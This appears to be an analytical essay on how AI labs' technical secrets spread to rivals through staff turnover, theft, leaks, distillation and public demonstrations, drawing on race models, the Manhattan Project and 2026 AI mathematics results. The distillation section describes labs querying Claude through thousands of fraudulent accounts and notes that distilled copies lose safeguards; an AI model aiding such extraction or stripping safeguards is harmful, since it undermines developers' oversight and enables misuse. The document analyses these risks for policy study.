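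How soon a secret gets out this way depends heavily on how many people know it. Suppose that each person who knows a secret has a 5% chance of joining a rival within a year, and that they decide independently. If ten people know it, the chance that none of them leaves for a rival is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

If 100 people know it, the chance is only 0.6%. The 5% figure is invented and may be too low. Abiri cites a finding by the recruitment company Randstad that 33% of AI-skilled workers with one to five years of experience had changed jobs in the previous year, though most presumably did not go to a direct rival. A company can restrict a technique to a small team, but a large training run needs many people who understand what they are running.

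### Theft, accidents and guesswork

The best-documented theft of AI secrets was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors said he took more than 500 confidential files over roughly a year. The files covered the hardware and software of the data centres where Google trains large models. Hals, in *La condamnation d'un ancien ingénieur de Google pour vol de secrets*, adds that they included chip designs meant to give Google an advantage over Amazon and Microsoft. While still employed at Google, Ding founded a company in China called Zhisuan. One of the company's documents mentioned Google's computing platform and contained the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

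Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024, almost two years after the thefts began. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions in August because the evidence did not prove that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. In that ruling he described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At the sentencing in September he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property".

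*Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Ding received one day less than a year in prison and had to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. He is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. So even a rather clumsy thief was able to take a great deal. But the convictions prove only that he stole the files, and his company would still have needed thousands of chips to make much use of them.

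Ding's case is known because he was caught, but a competent spy might never be caught. OpenAI suffered a breach in 2023 that exposed internal details of its AI development, but Reuters did not report it until July 2024, as Abiri's notes record. Any estimate of how long AI secrets last is therefore based on incomplete evidence, because outsiders never hear about the secrets a company has kept and may not hear about those a foreign government has stolen.

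Information about a model sometimes gets out without a court case or confirmed breach. In July 2023, about four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, SemiAnalysis published an account of its design. According to the account, the model had roughly 1.8 trillion weights and was a "mixture of experts", in which only part of the network works on each token. OpenAI has not confirmed this. If the account is accurate, some of the details that OpenAI withheld from its technical report stayed secret for much less time than the average in Mansfield's survey. An unconfirmed report is less useful to a rival than official disclosure would be, because a company about to spend $100 million on a training run would want to know whether the numbers are right.

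Companies also release information by accident. In spring 2026 Anthropic exposed draft material about its then-unannounced Mythos model and, separately, source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. The drafts revealed that a capability existed, and the code showed how Anthropic had built the software around its models. Neither gave full instructions for training a model. Leaked weights pose a greater risk of misuse. Abiri notes that after the weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked in March 2023, people soon built many other models from them.

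Finally, outsiders can try to infer details from a hosted model. Its speed and price are clues to its size, since a larger model costs more to run, but an engineering improvement or a decision to sell at a loss would distort these clues. Mertens and colleagues acknowledged that the outside estimates they used for proprietary models had "substantial uncertainty". Secrecy about size and data therefore seems to work reasonably well against people who can only use the model and guess.

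### Distillation

A rival may not need a model's technical details to copy some of its abilities. It can use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation requires only access to a model's answers, so keeping its architecture, size and training data secret does nothing to stop a rival from distilling it.

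Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If so, MiniMax began learning from the new model within a day of its release, even though the details of how Anthropic had trained it could remain secret for years.

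Other accusations followed the same pattern:

- OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives in February that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI and other US frontier labs", as Liu (2026), in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*, reported.
- In late June Anthropic accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 accounts for the same purpose, according to vc.ru's *Китай «отмахнулся» от обвинений в незаконной дистилляции ИИ-моделей*.
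- In September several US agencies issued an advisory that accused six Chinese companies, as described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*.
- OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation at the end of that month, as Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reported.

A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called the charges groundless and accused Washington of a double standard, since American companies use distillation too (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The spokesperson also threatened countermeasures if the United States used the charges as a pretext to act against Chinese companies. CNN asked the three companies that Anthropic had named for comment, but Liu's report contains no reply from any of them, and DeepSeek had not publicly answered OpenAI's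 allegations either. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* noted that many people have accused the American companies of training on other people's data without permission.

Even if the allegations are all true, it isn't clear how much distillation helped. Anthropic said that the rapid progress of these laboratories depended "in significant part" on American models. It has an interest in saying so, because it competes with them and supports the export controls that their progress seemed to discredit. It counted exchanges but did not measure how much they improved the resulting models. EconoTimes notes that the later disclosures also do not establish how important distillation is to Chinese AI as a whole.

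A rough calculation suggests that distillation supplements a laboratory's own work. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens (an invented figure), they would total 16 billion tokens. OpenAI's training-data summary for GPT-6 Astra, published under the EU's AI Act, reports at least 10 trillion tokens of text, over 600 times as much. Even if the exchanges were ten times as long, a rival would have to get most of its pre-training data elsewhere and pay for the computing power to use it. The exchanges would be more useful in later training, where a smaller number of good examples can teach a model to reason or write code. Anthropic said that the three laboratories had concentrated on reasoning, coding and the use of software tools.

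A developer can limit distillation by controlling what its model reveals and who may use it. OpenAI hides the raw reasoning of its o1 models partly for competitive reasons. Even so, its researchers believed that some rivals were training on reasoning obtained from o1, according to an anonymous source in The Information who had spoken to them. Anthropic says it has improved its detection of suspicious traffic, tightened its checks on new accounts and begun sharing information with other companies. These measures cannot fully prevent distillation as long as a company wants millions of customers, because rivals can train on the same answers that customers pay for.

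Distillation may also make misuse easier. Anthropic warned that the copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that the danger multiplies if a laboratory then publishes the weights. Moonshot published the weights of a new model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. If the allegations are right, someone who wanted to misuse Claude's abilities could then have got some of them from a downloaded model, without any of Anthropic's technical details.

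### Proposals for state-backed secrecy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that AI companies should guard their methods as governments guard military secrets. He believed that American laboratories were developing the techniques that would lead to AI more capable than people, and that their security was far too weak to keep these techniques from Chinese spies. He thought stolen techniques could make up for much of China's shortage of chips, so the United States would lose its lead unless the government helped the laboratories protect them.

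The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that believes advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction unless governments stop its development, wants stronger secrecy for a different reason. It hopes that governments will eventually restrict dangerous AI by controlling the chips needed to train it. MIRI's research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), points out that better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed. If a sufficiently efficient technique became public, people could train dangerous models on amounts of hardware too small for a government to monitor. Barnett and Scher therefore suggest that governments and developers may have to restrict the publication of high-risk techniques. They think the security of such secrets is probably even more neglected than the security of model weights. They list the rules for classified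 information, the Invention Secrecy Act and export controls on weapons technology as possible precedents.

Both arguments depend on secret techniques being worth a great deal. Mertens and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's own technique was worth about 2.2 times as much computing power as Meta's, which gives Aschenbrenner little support. But their estimate comes from models that predate most of the recent progress in reasoning, and Aschenbrenner was concerned with techniques that laboratories had yet to discover. Barnett and Scher also treat the importance of algorithmic secrets as an open question. They say these secrets could become very important if AI systems take over most AI research and rapidly improve the software without needing better chips.

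Government-grade security would help most against theft. It would do less to stop researchers from taking their knowledge elsewhere, which is the concern behind Abiri's objection. Governments can restrict where weapons scientists work, and Barnett and Scher mention an American programme that gave former Soviet scientists incentives not to work on nuclear technology. But AI researchers have many more potential employers than nuclear scientists, and they have built their careers in an international field. Abiri cites a finding that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had studied in China as undergraduates. If the United States excluded many of these people from its laboratories on security grounds, some would take what they know to the country's competitors.

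Security also cannot stop someone else from making the same discovery. MIRI's treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would address this by restricting the research itself. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and legally prohibit dangerous AI research, with inspections and other checks because the parties do not trust each other. If this worked, there would be fewer new secrets to steal or rediscover. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist, and verifying that nobody is researching a forbidden algorithm would be much harder than counting chips.

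## What a public demonstration tells competitors

A company that demonstrates a new model shows its rivals what is possible, even if it keeps every technical detail secret. The demonstration serves as an existence proof, the mathematical term for an argument that a solution exists, which does not necessarily help anyone find it. Rivals are more likely to attempt the same discovery if they know that somebody has succeeded, and even perfect security would not stop them from making it independently.

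Rivals can usually learn more from a demonstration than that a capability is possible. When OpenAI released GPT-4, they learned that a language model could pass a bar exam. They learned from the accompanying report roughly which approach had worked, a large Transformer with further training on human feedback. They could roughly estimate the model's running cost from the price of access, though a company may sell at a loss, and they could see from the subscriptions that customers would pay for it.

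Rivals differ in whether they need to learn that a capability is possible, which approach produces it, what it costs or whether customers want it. A laboratory that has believed in an approach for years gains little from proof that it works, but its managers may need evidence of demand before they spend much on a product. A government that doubts its own scientists may need only proof that the capability is possible.

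### A rival's decision to invest

Suppose that a rival thinks there is a chance $q$ that anyone can reach some goal with current techniques, and a chance $r$ that its own staff would succeed if so. Success would earn it $V$ and the attempt would cost $C$. If it cares only about expected profit, it invests when

$$q \times r \times V > C$$

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a rival would spend $300 million trying to build a capability and would earn $2 billion if it succeeded. The rival puts $q$, the chance that the capability is achievable, at 20%, and $r$, its own chance of success if it is achievable, at 50%. Its overall chance of success is therefore 10%, and its expected earnings are $200 million. This is less than the attempt would cost, so it does not invest. If another company then demonstrates the capability, $q$ rises to 100% and the rival's expected earnings rise to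 $1 billion. The rival now invests, although it has learned no technical details.

The demonstration would have made little difference to a more confident rival. A rival that had put $q$ at 90% from the start would have expected to earn $900 million and would already have been investing.

Technical details can matter more than the demonstration if the project is expensive. If the project cost $1.2 billion, the rival would stay out even after the demonstration. If the leading company then published details that cut the cost by a third, to $800 million, the rival would go ahead.

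A demonstration can also attract or deter competitors by changing $V$. Evidence of demand raises $V$, but the leading company may already have won most of the customers, which would lower it. In the original example, the rival would give up if the prize left for it fell below $600 million.

### Hiroshima, the Smyth Report and the spies

The classic example of an existence proof is the atomic bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. A few years earlier, nobody had known whether such a weapon was practical. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reports that estimates of the uranium-235 it would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons in 1939 and 1940. As the doubt shrank, American spending grew, and spending on the Manhattan Project reached 0.4% of the country's GDP by 1944. The formula above predicts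 this growth, although here $q$ rose because of the Americans' own research.

On the day the United States bombed Hiroshima, President Truman announced that the atomic bomb project had cost $2 billion and employed as many as 125,000 people. Other governments therefore learned that day both that a bomb was possible and roughly what it cost to develop.

The news was useful to scientists too. The British were holding ten German nuclear scientists at Farm Hall, a country house with hidden microphones. Werner Heisenberg at first refused to believe the announcement. About a week later he gave the others a lecture that explained fairly accurately how such a bomb could work. Few other people could have done this, because he had years of experience with uranium, and he also had some clues from the radio. But learning that the Americans had succeeded led him to redo a calculation that he had apparently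 got badly wrong.

The bombing of Hiroshima mainly changed the minds of Soviet politicians. Soviet spies had reported on the American project for years, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov had led a small Soviet programme since 1943. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put the work under a special committee led by Lavrentiy Beria and gave it enormous resources. The historian David Holloway argued in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet leaders had not grasped the bomb's importance until the Americans used it.

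Six days after Hiroshima, the American government published the Smyth Report, by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. It described how the Americans had produced plutonium in reactors and separated uranium-235 by several methods, but left out the design of the plutonium bomb and most of the engineering. A Soviet publisher soon printed a translation in a large edition. Engineers could learn from it which methods had worked, so they had less doubt about where to put their effort, but they still had to build the factories.

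Soviet spies supplied much of what Smyth had omitted. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was largely a copy. Holloway estimated that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. The programme's history gives this estimate some support, because Soviet physicists had also been working on a lighter and more powerful design of their own, which they tested successfully in 1951. The Soviet programme was also seriously constrained by its uranium supply, which a stolen design could not increase.

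Hiroshima probably influenced the Soviet Union's decision to make an all-out effort more than the stolen technical details did, but the details affected how soon it succeeded. People who cite Hiroshima to show that secrecy is pointless tend to ignore this effect on timing. Delaying rivals by a year or two would be very valuable to an AI company. But few AI rivals are as far behind as Kurchatov's team was in 1945, so technical details might save them less time.

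### Why knowing more can make a race more dangerous

A demonstration might also make rivals less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies this possibility with a simple model of several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. If $e$ is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

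Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium in each of three states of knowledge. In a Nash equilibrium, no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

If every team knows every team's capability, the result depends on the gap $\Delta$ between the best two. Suppose the leader chooses safety $s$. To overtake it, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below $s - \Delta$, which is then also its chance of a good outcome. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is $(1 - e)s$. The two options are equally good when

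$$s - \Delta = (1 - e)s, \quad \text{so} \quad s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

This is the highest level of safety the leader can choose without falling behind, capped at 1. A leader with a close rival therefore takes very few precautions.

If each team in a two-team race knows only its own capability $x$, it chooses $s = x/(1 + e)$, again capped at 1, so weaker teams take more risk than stronger ones. If no team knows even its own capability, both choose $s = \mu/(2e)$, because neither can tell whether skipping precautions is worth the risk.

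The next table shows the results of these formulas for a few cases with two teams. A larger $\mu$ means that differences in capability matter more relative to what a team can gain by skimping on safety.

| Enmity $e$ | Range of capability $\mu$ | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
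| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In this model, the race is always safest when the teams know nothing about capability, whether their own or the other team's. Learning about the other team makes the race more dangerous in three of the four rows. In the third row, where enmity is moderate and capability matters less, it makes the race safer, because a weak team that knows it is far behind has no reason to take risks.

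Armstrong and colleagues explained that AI researchers in 2013 knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was, so they could not tell how close they were to building it. An existence proof removes some of this ignorance and so moves teams toward the second state of knowledge, in which each team knows its own capability. In every row of the table, the step from the first state to the second increases risk more than the step from the second to the third. Published benchmark scores let teams compare themselves with each other, which moves them toward the third state.

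The model assumes one race with one winner, in which the best score always wins and teams cannot raise their capability by spending more. It therefore cannot represent a demonstration that causes a rival to buy more chips. It does include the number of competitors, and adding teams increases the danger when every team has full information. A demonstration could therefore also do harm by attracting new entrants.

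### When the result reverses

Emery-Xu and colleagues changed the assumption that the best score always wins. In their model, two states race to build a dangerous military technology, and the state with the higher score $k$ is merely more likely to win:

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{m k_i}}{e^{m k_i} + e^{m k_j}}$$

Here $e$ is the usual mathematical constant and $m$ is the race's "decisiveness". If two equally capable states start with the same precautions and one cuts its safety level by 0.2, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 55% when $m$ is 1, and to 77% when $m$ is 6. As $m$ grows without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

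Public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races, where luck matters little. In the main numerical example, with strong enmity, this happened when decisiveness ($m$) was above about 6. When luck matters more, two closely matched states gain little by cutting corners, so both become more careful. States that discover they are far apart in capability compete less anyway.

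Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrated this with historical cases. After the Soviet Union publicly demonstrated its abilities by launching Sputnik in October 1957, the United States, which was close behind, hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. South Africa developed nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race with its rivals. Most countries that could build nuclear weapons but know they are far behind have accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty instead.

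In the remaining case, Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", apparently hoping that the Americans would give up. The Americans believed they were behind and built missiles faster. By 1961 they had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. A boast that nobody can check may therefore provoke a race even when a real demonstration would have shown there was little to fear. Albert Einstein later made a similar point about the atomic bomb, writing that he would have done nothing for it had he known that the Germans would fail to build one.

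The four cases were chosen to illustrate the theory, so they can't do much to confirm it. Some experimental evidence supports part of the mechanism. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. Participants chose the unsafe option more often when they had fallen behind, and less often when they were ahead. But this finding comes from exploratory analyses of a simple game, and executives advised by a legal department may behave differently.

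Theories also differ on which laggards are dangerous. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is not very capable, or that faces only a moderately hostile leader, does not use a risky technology until it has caught up. Seeing a demonstration would not by itself make such a laggard reckless.

Competition between AI companies has not been very decisive so far. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have taken turns in the lead, and all three have kept large numbers of customers. By the reasoning of Emery-Xu and colleagues, public demonstrations would make this race safer than secrecy about capabilities would. That could change if the companies came to believe that the first to automate AI research would gain a permanent lead.

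Secrecy about capabilities also makes it harder for companies to keep an agreement to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models such agreements, with rivals observing a firm's internal progress only after a delay. A longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead before anyone responds, which makes cheating more tempting. A laboratory that hides its best model for six months puts less pressure on rivals to catch up, but they also have less reason to trust its promises.

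### Bostrom's distinction between kinds of openness

In his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had also worked on the 2013 model, distinguished openness about science and code from openness about capabilities.

He thought that sharing science and code would probably speed up AI a little. He worried more that it would bring competitors closer together, since those with the same algorithms would differ mainly in computing power and data. Suppose a leading developer needs six more months to make a finished system safe. It can take that time if it is a year ahead, but if it is only a month ahead, a less careful developer would overtake it. A developer also needs to be well ahead to take a precaution that makes its system slower or less capable without losing its lead.

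Bostrom thought openness about capabilities could help governments and other outsiders prepare for what was coming and invest more in safety if the risks looked serious. He noted that they would need to know about a project's plans and abilities, but not its technical details. Still, he called the overall effect mixed because in some models, including his own earlier one, this knowledge could intensify a race.

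The current practice of demonstrating models and withholding the details is fairly close to the combination that Bostrom's argument supports. But he assumed that withholding details would preserve the leader's advantage, and the distillation campaigns and staff turnover suggest that it may preserve much less than he hoped. He also thought that openness does little harm when advanced AI is still far away, because the information will have spread by the time it matters, though that argument was stronger in 2017 than it is now.

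### ChatGPT and Google

OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 is a useful test, because the company had already published the main method. That March, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had described InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that people had written, then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback, using a second model trained to predict how people would rank answers. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

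OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT with the same methods, with slight differences in how it collected the data. If rivals had mainly lacked knowledge of those methods, they should have reacted in March.

In December 2022, within a month of ChatGPT's launch, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and that chief executive Sundar Pichai had redirected several teams to work on AI products. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to users in the United States and Britain the following month.

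Another company's demonstration also led Google to withhold more technical details. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, had told his researchers in February to hold back their papers until the company had turned the work into products.

One objection is that Google already knew a capable chatbot could be built. Its researchers had invented the Transformer. It announced LaMDA, a large language model built for conversation, in May 2021 and published a paper about it in January 2022. In December 2022, CNBC reported that Pichai and Dean had told employees that Google had similar abilities but faced a greater risk to its reputation if a chatbot gave wrong answers. Google's estimate of $q$ in the investment formula was therefore already close to 100%.

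The launch of ChatGPT changed what Google released and what it spent money on much more than what its researchers knew. ChatGPT was free and became extremely popular despite its many mistakes, so Google learned that people wanted a chatbot and would put up with errors. It also learned that a competitor might take its search customers if Google kept waiting.

ChatGPT's release may also have made Google less careful. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) claims that a competitor's breakthrough often leads companies to cut short planned safety evaluations. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that one employee who tested Bard before its release had called it "a pathological liar". Employees' complaints do not establish what Google would have done without ChatGPT. But Google had kept its chatbots from the public for well over a year, citing such problems, and then released one within four months of a rival's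 success.

Anthropic had a working version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly out of concern about starting a race, Time later reported. It released Claude in March 2023, when the race was already under way. Holding Claude back may have delayed the race by a few months at most, because Anthropic could not stop OpenAI from starting it.

### Mathematical results from unreleased models

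ChatGPT was both a demonstration and a product, so the effect on rivals of seeing what it could do is hard to separate from the effect of losing customers to it. Laboratories have also presented mathematical results from models that the public could not use, including answers to famous open problems in 2026. Rivals could read the proofs but could not query or distill the models.

One case suggests how quickly a rival can match a publicly demonstrated result. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI disproved the unit-distance conjecture, a geometry problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős in 1946. Anthropic employees then tried the problem on their own unreleased model, Claude Mythos. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem* reports that Mythos found a "cute, simple proof" and often took a different route from OpenAI's. Mathematician Daniel Litt considered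 the result slightly worse than OpenAI's. Even if nobody told Mythos the answer, Anthropic's staff knew from OpenAI's result that a language model could solve the problem and that it was worth their computing power.

OpenAI made a bigger claim on 8 September, that an internal system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The problem asks whether a smoothly flowing fluid can develop a point where its velocity grows without limit. OpenAI's system produced a proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

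Why OpenAI attempted this proof is more informative than the proof itself. *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (The Pioneer, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's account, the company began on 1 September after hearing rumours that someone had resolved two of the Millennium problems. It tried several problems with a new model. About 10,000 copies of the system, working in parallel, exchanged 2.7 million messages and reached the result in 88 hours.

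If this account is accurate, a rumour alone led OpenAI to commit a great deal of computing power within days. The rumour probably stemmed from a project by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who worked at Anthropic but pursued the project privately. It may have been exaggerated, since the main results that Buckmaster dates to August concerned the related Euler and Boussinesq equations, but an exaggerated rumour would have had the same effect on OpenAI as an accurate one.

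But OpenAI may have known more than the rumour. Buckmaster said he contacted the company on 3 September because he had heard that information about their progress had reached it. He and OpenAI's researchers also give different accounts of their later conversations. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that OpenAI denied any ties to other research. If useful hints about the approach did leak, they would have helped OpenAI choose among the possible problems and methods. Outsiders can't establish what OpenAI knew, so the case is weaker evidence than it first appears that just knowing something can be done helps competitors do it.

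OpenAI published its written proof and a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. In September, independent mathematicians had not finished reviewing it. By November, many people considered the result credible, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic Mathematician Levent Alpöge Claims Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, but it had not yet received formal recognition.

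On 6 October, OpenAI followed this with *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which introduced 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs. The Next Web reported OpenAI's warning that the others could contain errors. Rivals probably learned more from the number of results than from any one of them. A model might solve a single famous problem because the problem happened to suit it, but hundreds of results are much harder to explain that way.

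On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reported that he had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks. Anthropic made no announcement. WFTV's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* reported that Alpöge posted a four-page note on his own website after asking Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about his "ability to announce".

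Outsiders checked this result unusually fast. Alpöge had released about 17 million lines of Lean code but no conventional paper. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* pointed out that Lean can confirm that an argument proves the statement at the top of a file, but not that this statement is the Riemann Hypothesis, which people had to check separately. A day later, the two organisations that lead work on Lean and its main library of mathematics certified both the statement and the proof. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they used several independent checking programs, two of which have formal proofs that they cannot accept a false argument. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

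The proof is very likely correct, though nobody yet fully understands it. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the Clay Institute had still not decided in early December whether Alpöge should get the prize. The institute's rules also require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

The demonstration was about as strong as an existence proof can be. Only a week earlier, forecasters had expected a solution around 2035, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, quoted in thezvi's post *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. A rival who shared that expectation had to revise its $q$ a great deal. Rivals also learned the mathematical approach, because Alpöge described the main idea and published the code. But they learned almost nothing about how Anthropic had made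 the model. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* noted that the announcement did not identify the version of Claude, and later reports described it only as an internal one.

OpenAI had disclosed more about the cost of running its model. It reported that its Navier–Stokes agents produced about 130 billion tokens, or 13 million each. A competitor could use these figures and its own running costs to estimate the price of a similar attempt. OpenAI did not disclose the cost of training the model.

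Rivals had responded to the earlier results by making their own attempts. Alpöge wrote that OpenAI's earlier work had shown him that Navier–Stokes "was going to fall", so each side had influenced the other. The public response to the Riemann proof was less concrete. According to Omni's *AI-chefen*, Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote on X that many physicists would call the atomic bomb simple homework by comparison, and he took the proof as a sign that superintelligence was close. Such a post takes little effort, and showing that the proof had changed what Meta was doing would require evidence about its spending or research plans.

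## Details and publicity compared in the GPT-3 and o1 cases

Evidence of how rivals responded does exist for an earlier model, GPT-3. OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020, and two years later Ben Cottier, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, traced how other developers came to have similar models. His report, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, covers events up to about September 2022, before ChatGPT. It is a rare attempt to estimate how much rivals gained from the details OpenAI published and how much they gained from simply hearing about the model.

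### How other developers caught up with GPT-3

Cottier called a model "GPT-3-like" if it predicted text, used its whole network for every token and took at least $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations to train, roughly a third of GPT-3's total. Of the nine models he studied closely, seven met this definition, including GPT-3. The other two, the Chinese model PanGu-α and EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B, seemed to be failed attempts at a GPT-3-like model. EleutherAI is an independent research collective. Connor Leahy, one of its co-founders, had trained his own version of GPT-2 as a student.

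Cottier worked from papers and other public sources and consulted about 30 people, more than half of whom had experience developing large language models. Most of his figures are best guesses with 90% intervals, which are ranges he was 90% confident contained the true value. The top of a range is often ten times the bottom. He also warned that many of his conclusions rested on argument and intuition, with little hard evidence.

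DeepMind, which had the same parent company as Google, finished training Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. DeepMind did not publish its paper on Gopher for another year. A team at Meta was the first to deliberately replicate GPT-3. It released OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3. OPT-175B was about 2% less accurate than GPT-3 on average across 14 tests.

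The main obstacle for rivals was the cost of computing power. Cottier estimated that OpenAI spent about $12 million on GPT-3's final training run and about $49 million on computing power for the whole project, including experiments and failed attempts. By 2022 Meta needed only about $6 million in total, partly because chips had improved. The next biggest obstacle was finding people with experience of training at this scale. Rivals had much less trouble getting data or learning the ideas behind GPT-3, most of which were public.

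OpenAI had published GPT-3's architecture, size and settings, but a spammer who had studied the GPT-3 paper carefully would still have been unable to build the model. Cottier was 85% confident that over the next two years the only publicly known GPT-3-like models came from technology companies with more than $10 million in capital, sometimes in partnership with universities or state bodies. Independent groups, very small companies and academics working alone had not built one. EleutherAI tried, using free chips from CoreWeave, but its model had 20 billion weights, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

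### What helped them

Cottier ranked the factors that made the development of GPT-3-like models easier or more likely, leaving aside the chips and staff that every developer needed. Publicity about GPT-3's capabilities ranked first, followed by donated computing power, such as CoreWeave's, and then free software for training large models, such as Nvidia's Megatron-LM.

The argument that publicity mattered more than technical details depends heavily on Google and DeepMind. Both already had the engineers, data and chips for a model like GPT-3. Cottier thought neither had realised how useful such a model would be, or how predictably language models improve with size. Once they realised this, they built their own. He did not think anything else OpenAI published about GPT-3 had helped them much.

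The table gives his main estimates. For anything OpenAI or others had not published, the figure is the time he thought publication would have saved.

| What a developer learned, or could have learned | Who benefited | Best estimate of the saving | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's settings | Anyone replicating GPT-3 | 8% of total computing cost | 1% to 20% |
| GPT-3's settings | EleutherAI | 1 month | 0 to 3 months |
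| Training code (not published) | EleutherAI | 2 months | 1 to 6 months |
| Training code (not published) | Meta | 2 weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |
| Large datasets and the code to prepare them (not available) | EleutherAI | 4 weeks | 1 to 10 weeks |
| That GPT-3 existed | Google and DeepMind | 6 months | 1 to 18 months |

The settings are numbers that a developer chooses before training, such as how far to adjust the model's weights at each step. Bad choices can ruin a training run, so developers usually test several options on smaller models first. To estimate what rivals saved by knowing GPT-3's settings, Cottier started with two guesses of how much of a project's computing power such tests take. His own was 35%, and one expert's was about 10%. He counted the expert's guess three times as heavily as his own, which gave an average of about 16%. He then halved this, because rivals who didn't know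 GPT-3's settings could have borrowed them from similar models. For a project like Meta's, he calculated a saving of about $440,000.

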